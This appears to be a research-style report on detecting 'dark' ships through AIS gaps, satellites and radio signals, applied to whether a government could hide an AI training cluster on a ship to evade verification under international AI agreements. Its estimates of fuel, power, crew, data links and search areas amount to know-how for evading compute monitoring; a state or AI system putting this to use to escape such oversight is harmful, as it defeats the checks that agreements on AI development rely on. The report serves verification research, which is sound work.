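# Detecting dark vessels at sea, and whether a ship carrying an AI cluster could stay hidden

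## How ships are tracked and why a hidden AI cluster at sea matters

Dark vessel detection means finding ships that do not appear in public tracking data. Most large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and anyone with a receiver can follow them. A ship that stops broadcasting disappears from this data, but it still reflects radar, shows up in photographs and gives off light, heat and other radio signals. Fisheries inspectors and sanctions investigators use these traces to find such ships. If governments agreed to limit AI development, they might be able to use the same methods to tell whether one government was running a large AI cluster on a ship or barge (a "compute ship").

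### What a ship broadcasts

The transponder that broadcasts a ship's position is part of the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, made AIS compulsory for most larger ships in the early 2000s to prevent collisions and help coastal authorities manage traffic. The transponder gets the ship's position from a satellite navigation receiver and transmits it automatically over VHF radio. The messages also include the ship's name, call sign, type, dimensions, course, speed and heading, and voyage details such as draught and destination.

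How often a set transmits depends on what the ship is doing. Under IMO's *Resolution MSC.570(109)* (2024), the standard for sets that ships install from 2029, a ship at anchor reports its position every three minutes, a ship moving at up to 14 knots every 12 seconds, and one moving faster than 23 knots every 3 seconds. Below 23 knots, a change of course shortens the interval. The set also sends the ship's name, size and other fixed details every six minutes. Sets already at sea transmit at much the same intervals. Even a ship at anchor all day sends about 480 position reports, so several hours of silence near a good receiver stand out.

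VHF signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a coast station can receive messages from ships out to roughly the horizon, a few tens of nautical miles for a well-placed antenna. Satellites in low orbit pick up the same messages farther out, but less reliably, because each satellite passes over only part of the time and messages from crowded waters interfere with one another.

Two numbers in the broadcast identify the ship. The Maritime Mobile Service Identity is the address of the ship's radio station. It includes a country code, so it changes when the ship changes flag. The IMO number belongs to the hull and stays the same through every change of name, owner or flag, so it is the more useful number to an investigator. Either number can be false. People enter some AIS data by hand, and a crew can broadcast a false position or identity, which is called spoofing. Under the 2024 standard,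 which is meant to make this harder, only an authorised agent of the manufacturer should be able to change the IMO number in an AIS set, and the set should detect attempts to disable it.

IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) will let ships replace AIS with its successor, the VHF data exchange system (VDES), from 1 January 2028. VDES adds authentication, which should reduce spoofing, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). But shipowners may choose either system, so unauthenticated AIS will probably stay in use for years.

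Tracking companies and non-profit groups publish AIS data against the wishes of IMO, which created the system. IMO's *AIS transponders* recounts that in December 2004 the organisation's safety committee condemned the publication of ship data on the web as a danger to ships and ports. Most searches for dark vessels start from the records these companies and groups publish.

### Which ships must carry AIS, and which need not

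The duty comes from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The table follows IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002); the 2026 amendment keeps the same size limits. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight. A ship of 300 gross tonnage is perhaps 40 metres long.

| Vessel | Duty to carry AIS |
|---|---|
| Ship of 300 gross tonnage or more on an international voyage | Yes |
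| Cargo ship of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages | Yes |
| Passenger ship of any size | Yes |
| Cargo ship below these sizes | No |
| Fishing vessel | The flag state decides how far the rule applies |
| Barge or other craft without an engine | Yes at the sizes above, unless the flag state grants a general exemption |
| Warship, naval auxiliary, or other government ship used only for non-commercial service | No, though SOLAS encourages such ships to follow the chapter where practicable |

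The flag state is the country that registers the ship and whose law applies aboard it on the high seas, where other states generally need its consent to board. It also has considerable discretion over AIS. Besides the general exemption for craft without engines, it can excuse individual ships when the voyage makes the full rules unreasonable or unnecessary. A barge on a towline is a separate craft, but when a barge and the tug that pushes it form a rigid, purpose-built unit, SOLAS counts them as a single ship, so the exemption for craft without engines would not seem to cover them.

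Ships that carry AIS must keep it on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. A cargo ship that switches it off to load sanctioned oil is breaking that rule. But to someone searching satellite images, a dark vessel is any ship that does not appear in public AIS data, and many such ships are breaking no rule. They can be frigates, fishing boats whose flag states do not require AIS, exempt barges, or law-abiding freighters whose messages no receiver picked up. A ship can also break the rules without being dark, by broadcasting a false identity.

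A government hiding a compute ship could also be its flag state, and could run it as a naval auxiliary. SOLAS would then give nobody grounds to complain about a missing AIS signal. If the parties to an AI agreement wanted sailing without AIS to count as a violation, they would have to write that rule themselves.

Governments also receive regular reports of ships' identities and positions through Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), a separate system from AIS. A ship missing from public AIS data may still appear there. In May 2026 IMO's safety committee approved a change that would give coastal states standard LRIT reports free of charge, and put its adoption on the agenda for December. But LRIT is also part of SOLAS chapter V, so the exception for naval and government ships applies to it too.

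### Detection, identification and confirmation

Suppose a radar satellite passes over open ocean 400 kilometres from land, and the image shows a bright object about 200 metres long. No AIS message came from that spot in the hour before or after. From this detection, an analyst knows that a ship was there at that minute and how big it is, but not which ship it is, because thousands of merchant ships are about that long.

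Identification means tying the object to a particular ship, ideally by its IMO number. An analyst might match it to a bulk carrier of the right length whose AIS track stopped nearby two days earlier, or a patrol aircraft might photograph the number on the stern. The analyst can then look up the ship's builder, owners and past voyages. Confirmation means establishing what the ship carries and does, and it takes different evidence because identifying a ship doesn't show what is in its hold today.

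Underwater listening can also detect a source without identifying it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a hydrophone could pick up the transformers of a data centre on the seabed from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships' generators, offshore platforms and wind farms produce the same hum at 100 or 120 hertz, so hearing it does little to identify the source. Similarly, a claim that a satellite search method finds nine ships in ten normally refers to detecting ships, not identifying them.

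### Why AI agreements need to find undeclared compute

Several groups have drafted international agreements to limit the training of the most powerful AI models, which they fear could cause a catastrophe. Most of the drafts focus on hardware because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, while algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather the vast majority of AI chips, and every cluster above a small size, into monitored facilities.

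Such a scheme fails if a party keeps a stock of undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the task in two. Inspectors must check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that no undeclared computing exists on a scale that matters. The second is harder because it means proving a negative. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail, since the signs weaken as the facility shrinks. Existing proposals also covered it less than they covered the monitoring of known sites.

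Six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance, though researchers disagree about how large a role it should have. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list remote sensing among the methods a country can use without the suspect's permission, and note that nuclear inspectors already rely on satellite images. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat satellites and intelligence work mainly as ways to limit how much a state can leave out of its declarations. Baker and colleagues see satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, such as monitoring devices on chips and protection for whistleblowers.

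*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory. This would work even if a developer spread its training over many small sites.

This argument is strong for chips not yet made but weaker for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million AI chips to a company that owns them. They expect that much of the remainder could also be traced, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take a tenth of those, so someone would still have to search for it, at least when the agreement began.

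On land, there is plenty of evidence for finding AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI catalogues them from satellite images, permits and company statements, as described in its *Methodology*. Its analysts look in the images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and they follow a site from the first clearing of the ground. Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is presumably just uncatalogued rather than secret. Satellite images can also be used to check company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the two at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies.

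This routine works less well for a ship, which has no cleared plot, no local building permit and, if it makes its own power, no substation. It may also have moved by the time the next image is taken. Wasil and colleagues list pumping heat into a large body of water among the ways to defeat remote sensing, and a ship at sea could do this. Teague and colleagues judged seabed data centres an unlikely hiding place, largely because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, but a crew on a surface ship could reach the racks to make them. A movable cluster would not necessarily be a sign of cheating. Harack and colleagues suggest research on monitoring containerised data centres that armed forces could move to undisclosed locations for their own security.

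### From chips to megawatts

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI divides a cluster's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use this number format.

H100-equivalents can also be used to estimate how long a compute ship would have to stay hidden. Draft agreements usually limit the total number of operations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten found four with a strict limit of this kind, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at a plausible 40% of its peak speed would reach the highest limit in about five months and the lowest in under four hours. Under the lowest limit, a forbidden run could end before a satellite passed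 over again, so searchers would have a better chance of finding the ship during the weeks it spent there before and after the run.

Power matters more than chip count when searching for a ship, because it determines how much fuel the ship burns and how much heat it must shed. An H100 alone draws 0.7 kilowatts. Its share of processors, switches and cooling adds to that, and published totals differ in what they include. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt each. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each. The formula in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) multiplies chip power by 2.03 to account for the rest of the server, then by a factor for cooling and other building loads, giving about 1.6 kilowatts per H100.

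The calculations below use 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, because the lowest figure probably leaves out too much of the supporting equipment. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 15 megawatts, and one of 100,000 needs 150 megawatts.

This figure is too high for newer chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) puts the throughput of a cluster built with Nvidia's later GB200 at 1.9 times that of an H100 cluster on the same power budget, which lowers the figure to about 0.8 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a data centre in Nebraska, projects a further drop. It gives the site 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts today, counting only the computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or roughly 0.44 kilowatts each. A ship carrying 2028 chips might need less than a third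 of the power assumed here for the same computing, so it would be smaller, give off less heat and be harder to detect.

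## What a compute ship would need and what it would look like

No large floating data centre is operating yet, as Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) noted on 1 December, so searchers have no photographs of a compute ship to work from. However, designs published by shipbuilders and shipping lines indicate how much computing fits into a hull.

### What companies have built and what they have only designed

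The existing floating data centres are small and stay in port. Nuclear Engineering International's *ABS explores floating nuclear data centres* mentions one at Stockton, California, that uses river water for cooling. Another is in Yokohama, where a group led by the shipping line NYK put containers of servers on a float in 2025. The float measures 25 by 80 metres and is powered by solar panels and batteries, according to NYK's *Parties Sign MoU to Realize Offshore Floating Green Data Center* (2025). Kshetri (2026), in *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, reports that the Yokohama trial will run until March 2027, and that the Singaporean company Keppel began building a four-storey floating data centre in 2026 and plans to open it in 2028.

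The larger projects are all still designs. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, seems closest to an order. In April 2026, two classification societies, which check ships against technical rules, gave its 50-megawatt design approval in principle (Samsung Heavy Industries, *SHI Seeks Entry into the U.S. Market with Floating Data Centers*, 2026). This means they see no basic obstacle to the concept meeting their rules, but it is not a permit to build. One of the two, the American Bureau of Shipping, gave a 200-megawatt version the same approval in August and agreed to review the smaller design in detail (ABS, 2026).

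Samsung's approved 50-megawatt design includes its own generators, but the first two units it hopes to sell, planned for a river in Texas, would connect to the local grid instead of depending on them. At the start of December, those units had neither a tenant nor a construction contract. The 50 megawatts is computing capacity alone, according to w.media's *SHI and M3 sign agreement to build 50 MW floating data center* (2026), so each unit would draw somewhat more in total.

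Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), a Japanese shipping company, plans to convert old ships instead. Its partner in one project is Kinetics, an arm of Karpowership, which owns a fleet of floating power stations called powerships. Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform* describes a ship about 120 metres long that would carry 20 to 73 megawatts of computing. A powership alongside would supply the electricity, although SWZ Maritime's *Kinetics and MOL to develop floating data centre platform* (2025) also lists the land grid, solar farms and offshore wind as options. In port, the ship would send and receive data over fibre-optic cable. The partners say it could also run while sailing, using satellite links.

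MOL and the Japanese industrial group Hitachi are still studying whether MOL's second project is feasible. MarineLink's *MOL, Hitachi to Develop Floating Data Centers from Used Ships* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest start. The companies expect a conversion to take about a year and want to place the ships in ports or rivers.

Seatrium, a Singaporean yard, has approval in principle for a 30-megawatt barge made of six 5-megawatt modules. The barge has no propulsion engine and would sit at a jetty, but it would generate its own power, according to Offshore Magazine's *Seatrium and Mocean push offshore data center concepts*. The Scottish company Mocean instead wants to operate wave-powered units in open water and send their data by satellite. Each unit would produce only 0.5 to 1 megawatt, and Mocean doesn't expect commercial use before 2030.

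So nearly all of these companies plan to stay close to land. ABS's *Pathways to a Low Carbon Future Floating Nuclear Power Data Center*, a study of a 70-megawatt barge, assumes a pier because it found no satisfactory way to provide a data link, staff access and backup power offshore. NYK's group reached much the same view in October 2026. It now regards port sites as a step towards offshore ones, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026).

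These problems arise partly because a business has to answer customers quickly and compete on price with data centres on land. A government hiding a cluster could accept high costs and slow links. The projects are therefore good evidence of how much computing a hull can hold, but weak evidence of whether a ship could run it far from shore.

### The "BlueSea" barge of 2023

In late 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI, a group called Del Complex advertised the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster as a way to escape AI rules. It promised solar-powered barges in international waters, each with more than 10,000 H100s and armed guards.

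It was never a real project. Data Center Dynamics reports that Vice journalists traced it to Sterling Crispin, an artist and programmer, and that Del Complex calls itself an "alternate reality corporation". Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* found that the pictures were reworked photographs of a floating power station in the Dominican Republic. Crispin denied dealing in satire and said the company was legally registered, but nobody has produced a barge.

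The solar power would not have been enough either. A cluster of that size needs 15 megawatts day and night. Solar panels average perhaps 40 watts per square metre over a full day, so they would have to cover about 375,000 square metres, or roughly 50 football pitches. Del Complex later added gas turbines to its description.

### Fuel for six months

A ship far from land would normally have to burn fuel to make its electricity. If the cluster and its cooling draw 50 megawatts, and the engines turn half of the fuel's energy into electricity (about the best that large marine gas engines achieve), the engines use 100 megajoules of fuel every second, or 8.64 million megajoules a day. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so the ship would burn 173 tonnes a day, or about 31,400 tonnes over six months (182 days).

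A standard large LNG carrier has a total tank capacity of 174,000 cubic metres. LNG weighs about 0.45 tonnes per cubic metre, so a full cargo is roughly 78,000 tonnes.

| Electrical power | H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each | LNG per day | LNG in six months | Share of one large cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6,700 | 35 t | 6,300 t | 8% |
| 50 MW | 33,000 | 173 t | 31,400 t | 40% |
| 150 MW | 100,000 | 518 t | 94,300 t | 121% |

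A 50-megawatt ship with a full cargo of LNG could therefore run for about 15 months without refuelling. At 150 megawatts, the same cargo would last 150 days. This is about a month short of the six months, but still just long enough for the cluster to reach the highest limit in the draft agreements.

These times are upper limits because the racks also need space and the ship uses fuel to sail and support its crew. If the owner gave up one of the carrier's four tanks to make room for the racks, the remaining LNG would last about 11 months at 50 megawatts and just under four months at 150 megawatts.

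How long the fuel lasts also depends on the type of power plant. Simple gas turbines convert perhaps 40% of the fuel's energy to electricity, which would cut the 150-megawatt ship's endurance from 150 days to 120. Fuel cells might reach 60% and extend it to 180 days. James (2026), in *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*, reports that LNG fuel cells are an option for Samsung's 50-megawatt design.

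Fuel oil makes it even easier to avoid refuelling. It holds about 40 megajoules per kilogram, less than LNG, but it is much denser and needs no refrigerated tanks. With engines of the same efficiency, six months at 50 megawatts takes about 39,000 tonnes of oil, which fits in a common type of product tanker about 180 metres long. Six months at 150 megawatts takes about 118,000 tonnes, which fits in a crude oil tanker of around 275 metres. The engines would be ordinary, since many powerships already burn heavy fuel oil.

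A small ship could not store enough fuel to run at 50 megawatts for six months. The ship in the MOL and Kinetics design measures 9,731 gross tonnage, which under the international formula corresponds to an enclosed volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. Six months of LNG would fill 70,000 cubic metres, about twice the volume of the whole ship, and even oil would not fit. If the generators were on a separate powership, that ship would have to store the fuel instead. If neither ship could store enough, an LNG supply vessel with a typical capacity of 7,500 cubic metres would have to deliver about 3,400 tonnes every 20 days, or nine times in six months.

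Refuelling at sea is therefore avoidable at all three sizes if the ship is large enough, so searchers can't count on catching a compute ship while it takes on fuel. A small ship has to meet other vessels regularly to refuel, and each meeting gives searchers another chance to find it.

Nuclear power would remove the need for fuel deliveries. Orrick's *Commercial Maritime Nuclear Power* (2026) notes that ships have used it for more than seven decades. The ABS barge would have four small reactors, but ABS rates these designs' maturity as low. For the near future, a nuclear compute ship is realistic only for the few states that already build naval or icebreaker reactors, and other governments watch those states' nuclear ships closely. A nuclear ship would also give off more heat than a gas-powered one. The ABS barge would release up to 200 megawatts of heat while generating 70 megawatts of electricity,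 whereas an efficient gas engine would release about 140 for the same output.

### Generators, cooling and the sea

Most merchant ships have generators of only a few megawatts, because their main engine turns the propeller directly. A 50-megawatt compute ship would need three of the largest marine generator engines running at once, and a 150-megawatt ship would need nine, plus spares. However, LNG carriers with electric propulsion can have about 40 megawatts of generators, and large cruise ships have more. An owner could use much of that power for chips when the ship is not moving, so these types are among the first worth checking.

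Training is also unusually demanding on a generator, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Genco writes in *Floating Data Centers* that the power draw can rise or fall by 30 to 60% within milliseconds. On a 50-megawatt ship that is a change of 15 to 30 megawatts, and no engine can adjust that fast. A land grid helps absorb such swings, but a ship on its own would need large batteries, or software that keeps the chips busy during the pauses, which would burn extra fuel. For its barge, ABS suggests evening out slower changes in demand with batteries in 20-foot containers on deck, which would look like cargo on a container ship.

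Cooling is easier at sea than on land. Fresh water in a closed loop can carry heat from the servers to a heat exchanger, where pumped seawater can absorb it. ABS says the limit on warming this seawater is usually about 10°C in open water and can be as low as 2°C near the coast. With a 10°C rise, a 50-megawatt cluster needs about 1.25 tonnes of seawater a second, and with a 2°C rise it needs about 6.25 tonnes. The warm discharge may be visible to heat-sensing satellites. Most of the engines' waste heat leaves through the funnel and their cooling water.

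The racks take up little of the ship. A rack with five H100 servers weighs 0.8 tonnes, according to ABS. Each server holds eight chips, so 100,000 chips fill 2,500 racks weighing about 2,000 tonnes. Six months of LNG to power them weighs 47 times as much. The racks would have to sit close together in a compact hall because the cables connecting them have limited range. Teague and colleagues note that copper cables between racks work up to about 3 metres, and the usual optical links to the first layer of switches up to about 50 metres.

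Cooling equipment can take more room than the racks. The air-cooling system in the ABS study occupies about 300 square metres of floor for every 2.5 megawatts and needs 9.2 metres of headroom. At 20 megawatts, the bottom of the range for the MOL and Kinetics ship, this system would fill two-thirds of the ship's enclosed volume, so reaching 73 megawatts on the same ship would require much denser liquid cooling. Larger ships have more than enough space. MOL says a car carrier has about 54,000 square metres of floor, but its low decks would need rebuilding to fit the air-cooling system.

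Salt and motion are harder to judge, because nobody has published results from a large AI cluster at sea. Salt air corrodes electrical contacts, so the hall would need to be sealed and supplied with filtered air. The Yokohama trial is meant to test resistance to this corrosion, according to Energy Central's *Floating offshore the next frontier for data centers*. Rolling and engine vibration could loosen connectors and strain coolant pipes. The Next Web's *Samsung wants to float AI data centres in Texas* reports that Samsung and the server maker Supermicro agreed in 2026 to test AI servers in river and offshore conditions. Navies and cruise lines have run ordinary servers at sea for decades, so motion will probably raise the failure rate rather than rule out a cluster.

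### Repairs, spare parts and crew

Meta's 2024 figures from training the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s are still the most detailed public data on how often a large cluster fails, according to Teague and colleagues (2026). Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Newer chips may fail more or less often.

If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 33,000 H100s would have about 16 interruptions a day, and one of 100,000 would have about 47. An interruption doesn't always require an urgent repair, because software can restart the run on spare machines and a technician can fix the broken one later. Meta reported that automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions in its own run, and that staff had to make a major intervention only three times.

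Technicians would still have to make repairs eventually. The common faults that Teague and colleagues list include unstable network links, which staff often fix by unplugging and reconnecting a connector or wiping dust off a fibre. If half of the 47 daily interruptions on the largest ship each led to two hours of work, repairs would take about 47 hours of labour a day, or four people working 12-hour shifts. The ship would also need specialists in networks, cooling and power, engineers for its nine large engines, and an ordinary ship's crew, which is typically 20 to 25 people on a merchant ship. The total would probably be several dozen people. ABS thinks a 200-megawatt offshore barge would need quarters for a permanent crew and possibly a helipad.

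The crew could stay aboard for the six months, because many seafarers work contracts at least that long. The ship would not need to call at a port for spare parts either, because it could carry them. According to press coverage that Genco cites, faulty chips and their memory caused about half of the Llama 3 interruptions. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, which is pessimistic, 1.3% of the chips would have been lost in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 4.3%, or 4,300 chips, in six months. The replacements would fill about 540 servers of 130 kilograms each, or 70 tonnes of cargo. The ship would also need spare switches, cables and pumps, but they would weigh little compared with the fuel.

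### Why training needs less contact with shore than serving users

During training, the heavy data traffic stays inside the cluster, where the chips exchange results many times a minute over the cables between the racks. The crew can load the training data before departure. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for Llama 3. At roughly four bytes each, that is about 60 terabytes of text, which fits on a few hard drives. Images and video would take more space, but a crew could still carry them aboard.

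The finished model is smaller still. Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A satellite link of 100 megabits per second could send them ashore in about 18 hours, or someone could carry them off on a single drive. During training, engineers on land might want progress reports, which need very little capacity, but the ship wouldn't have to send any if the engineers were aboard.

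Serving users is different because the ship would have to receive requests and send answers at all hours, usually within seconds. Even if each of 33,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second, the text would be only roughly one gigabit per second, which several satellite terminals could handle. But the ship would have to transmit all the time, and its customers' traffic would lead back to it. A satellite operator could notice this pattern of traffic, and any break in the link would stop the service.

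Training a model and serving the public differ less in how much outside contact they need than they did a few years ago. Developers now do part of their training by letting a model practise tasks, some of which involve live websites or outside software. A ship would need either a connection to these or copies of them aboard. A government might also use a model on the ship for its own research instead of serving the public. AI agents could do most of the work aboard and send home only the results, which would need as little contact as training does. A ship without a data cable or constant radio traffic could therefore still be carrying an AI cluster.

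### What a searcher could look for

A merchant ship at anchor usually needs only a megawatt or two of electricity. A compute ship would run its engines close to full power for months, whether or not it was moving, and this is probably its most distinctive feature. Many of its other features would be out of sight inside the hull. MOL estimates that the conversion would take about a year in a shipyard, where inspectors might find the ship before it sailed.

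The table below applies the calculations above to three cluster sizes. The row for 2028 chips uses the projected 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, with a small allowance for cooling.

| Feature | 10 MW | 50 MW | 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each | 6,700 | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| H100-equivalents with 2028 chips | About 20,000 | About 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Length of a ship that can carry six months of fuel oil | About 130 m | About 180 m | About 275 m |
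| LNG deliveries in six months if the ship stores little fuel | 2 | 9 | 28 |
| Large generator engines running | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Total heat released to air and water | 20 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| Seawater needed to cool the cluster, at a 10°C rise | 0.25 t per second | 1.25 t per second | 3.75 t per second |
| Likely changes to the outside | Few; perhaps a larger funnel and extra water outlets | Several exhausts, large water outlets, possibly battery containers | Many exhausts, very large water outlets, added crew quarters, possibly a helipad |
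| Existing ships with a similar power plant | Car ferry | Large cruise ship or medium powership | Large powership |

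## Listening for a ship's transponder and other radio signals

When a crew switches off its ship's transponder, the ship's track in the AIS record stops in open water. But tracks often stop for ordinary reasons too, so an analyst has to work out which gaps are deliberate.

### Why AIS messages stop

*Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems transmissions* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic causes of gaps: too many ships transmitting at once, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and deliberate switching off. Crowding mainly affects satellites. Ships within range of one another take turns on the AIS channels, but a satellite receives messages from many such groups at once, and the messages collide.

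Patchy coverage also causes gaps. A ship sailing away from the coast can drop out of the record between the last shore station and the first satellite pass. Jamming satellite navigation has a similar effect because the ship's receiver can no longer determine its position, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026).

| Cause | What the record looks like | How to check |
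|---|---|---|
| Crowded channels | Many ships in a busy area lose messages | Compare the ship with its neighbours |
| Poor satellite coverage | Gaps of minutes to hours that recur as satellites come and go | Look up how many messages a day satellites normally receive there |
| Leaving the range of shore stations | Many tracks break at a similar distance from the coast | Map where other ships' tracks break |
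| Weak or faulty set | One ship has gaps wherever it goes | Compare the gap with the ship's own history |
| Jamming | Ships of all kinds drop out together in one region | Check known areas of interference |
| Switching off | A ship with frequent messages falls silent while its neighbours stay visible | Rule out the other causes |

Ford and colleagues quantified these comparisons using one month of data on more than 400 vessels in the Arafura Sea, north of Australia. They estimated the chance *p* of receiving at least one message from a ship in a given hour, depending on the place and the day. A gap of *L* hours then has the probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*L*. Six silent hours have a probability of about 1 in 20,000 where reception is good and *p* is 0.8, but about 1 in 19 where *p* is 0.2, so a gap there means very little.

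The method then divides each gap's probability by the ship's average. A ship with a bad transponder has many improbable gaps, so one more does not stand out. But a crew that often switches its transponder off also looks much like a crew with a faulty one. The formula also treats each hour as independent, although a broken antenna silences a ship for many hours in a row. This probably makes long technical gaps look rarer than they are.

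The ships with the most suspicious gaps included tugs, pilot boats and military vessels, as well as several with known links to illegal fishing. One, an oil products tanker, repeatedly went silent along the boundary between Australian and Indonesian waters, and Ford and colleagues thought it was probably refuelling illegal fishing boats. A compute ship with small tanks would need similar refuelling visits, and gaps in its supplier's track might be easier to find than the ship itself.

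### What the gaps of fishing fleets show

The largest study of deliberate gaps covers fishing vessels. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, analysed 3.7 billion AIS messages that these vessels sent from 2017 to 2019. They counted a gap as deliberate only if it met four conditions:

- It lasted at least 12 hours. Over shorter periods, the number of satellites overhead varies too much.
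- It happened more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded coastal waters and the edge of shore-station coverage.
- Satellites normally received more than 10 positions per vessel per day in that area.
- Receivers had picked up at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap.

The team chose the last threshold by testing different rules on deliberate gaps labelled with data from another AIS provider. Of the gaps that the final rule classified as deliberate, 86% really were deliberate. The team preferred missing some cases to accusing the wrong vessels, and judging by its published scores, the rule found only about half of the deliberate gaps in the test data.

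The rule picked out 55,368 gaps across the whole record, by 5,269 vessels from 101 flag states. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one gap. The gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea. The upper figure, more than 4.9 million hours, counts gaps longer than two weeks in full. Tuna purse seiners, which catch whole schools in a large net, went dark most, for up to 21% of their time.

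About 40% of the hidden time fell in four areas: off Argentina (16%), in the Northwest Pacific (13%), off West Africa (8%) and near Alaska (3%). To find out why, Welch and colleagues trained a statistical model to tell places with deliberate gaps from places where vessels fished without them. The best predictor, with 49% of the model's explanatory weight, was loitering by refrigerated cargo ships, which collect catches at sea. Distance from shore ranked third, at 13%, with deliberate gaps most likely around 200 nautical miles out, where most countries' exclusive fishing waters end.

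Some of the other drivers suggest legal motives. Trawlers went dark mostly in rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors, and tuna purse seiners did so near areas with pirate attacks. The trawlers off Alaska remained visible to US authorities through a separate monitoring system. But the *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside them. The model relates gaps to places, so it can't show why a particular crew switched off.

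Most gaps in ships' transponder signals have technical causes. In the northeast Pacific, gaps of 12 hours or more hid 6 to 19% of fishing vessel activity, but vessels had deliberately switched off their transponders for only 11 to 16% of that hidden time, according to Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2024), in *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*. The true share is probably somewhat higher because their rule for identifying deliberate gaps misses many of them. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a proposal for automated detection, therefore recommends weighing a missing signal against coverage, weather, equipment failure and legal exemptions instead of treating every gap as an alarm.

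A long gap in transmissions is more suspicious when it comes from a large merchant ship. Fishing vessels mostly carry Class B sets, which are simpler and transmit less often. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) found them on 75% of fishing vessels in US coastal data from January 2024, while 99% of cargo vessels had the full Class A type. A faulty Class A set could stay silent for months, but people would still see an ordinary cargo ship when it called at ports during that time.

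### From a last message to a search area

Suppose satellites receive 40 positions a day from a tanker 300 nautical miles from land, and the messages stop at midnight. By noon, the gap meets all four conditions for fishing vessels. The analyst knows which ship it is, where it was at midnight and roughly how fast it can go. If its top speed is 15 knots, the ship must be inside a circle whose area grows with the square of the time since midnight.

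The last column of the table uses a European Space Agency (ESA) figure for Unseenlabs, a French company that locates ships by their radio signals. One of its satellites can search up to 300,000 square kilometres in a pass.

| Time since last message | Greatest distance | Area to search, if all of it is sea | Satellite passes to cover it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 90 nautical miles | 87,000 km² | 1 |
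| 12 hours | 180 nautical miles | 349,000 km² | 2 |
| 24 hours | 360 nautical miles | 1.4 million km² | 5 |
| 48 hours | 720 nautical miles | 5.6 million km² | 19 |
| 7 days | 2,520 nautical miles | 65 million km² | About 220 |

If the tanker reappears, the area it could have visited shrinks. For example, if its messages resume after 48 hours, 400 nautical miles from where they stopped, it could have sailed 720 nautical miles in that time. Any place it visited must therefore lie on a route of at most that length between the two known positions. The possible places form an ellipse of about 1.2 million square kilometres, roughly a fifth of the 48-hour circle. The direct trip takes 27 hours, which leaves 21 hours unaccounted for, enough time to meet another ship.

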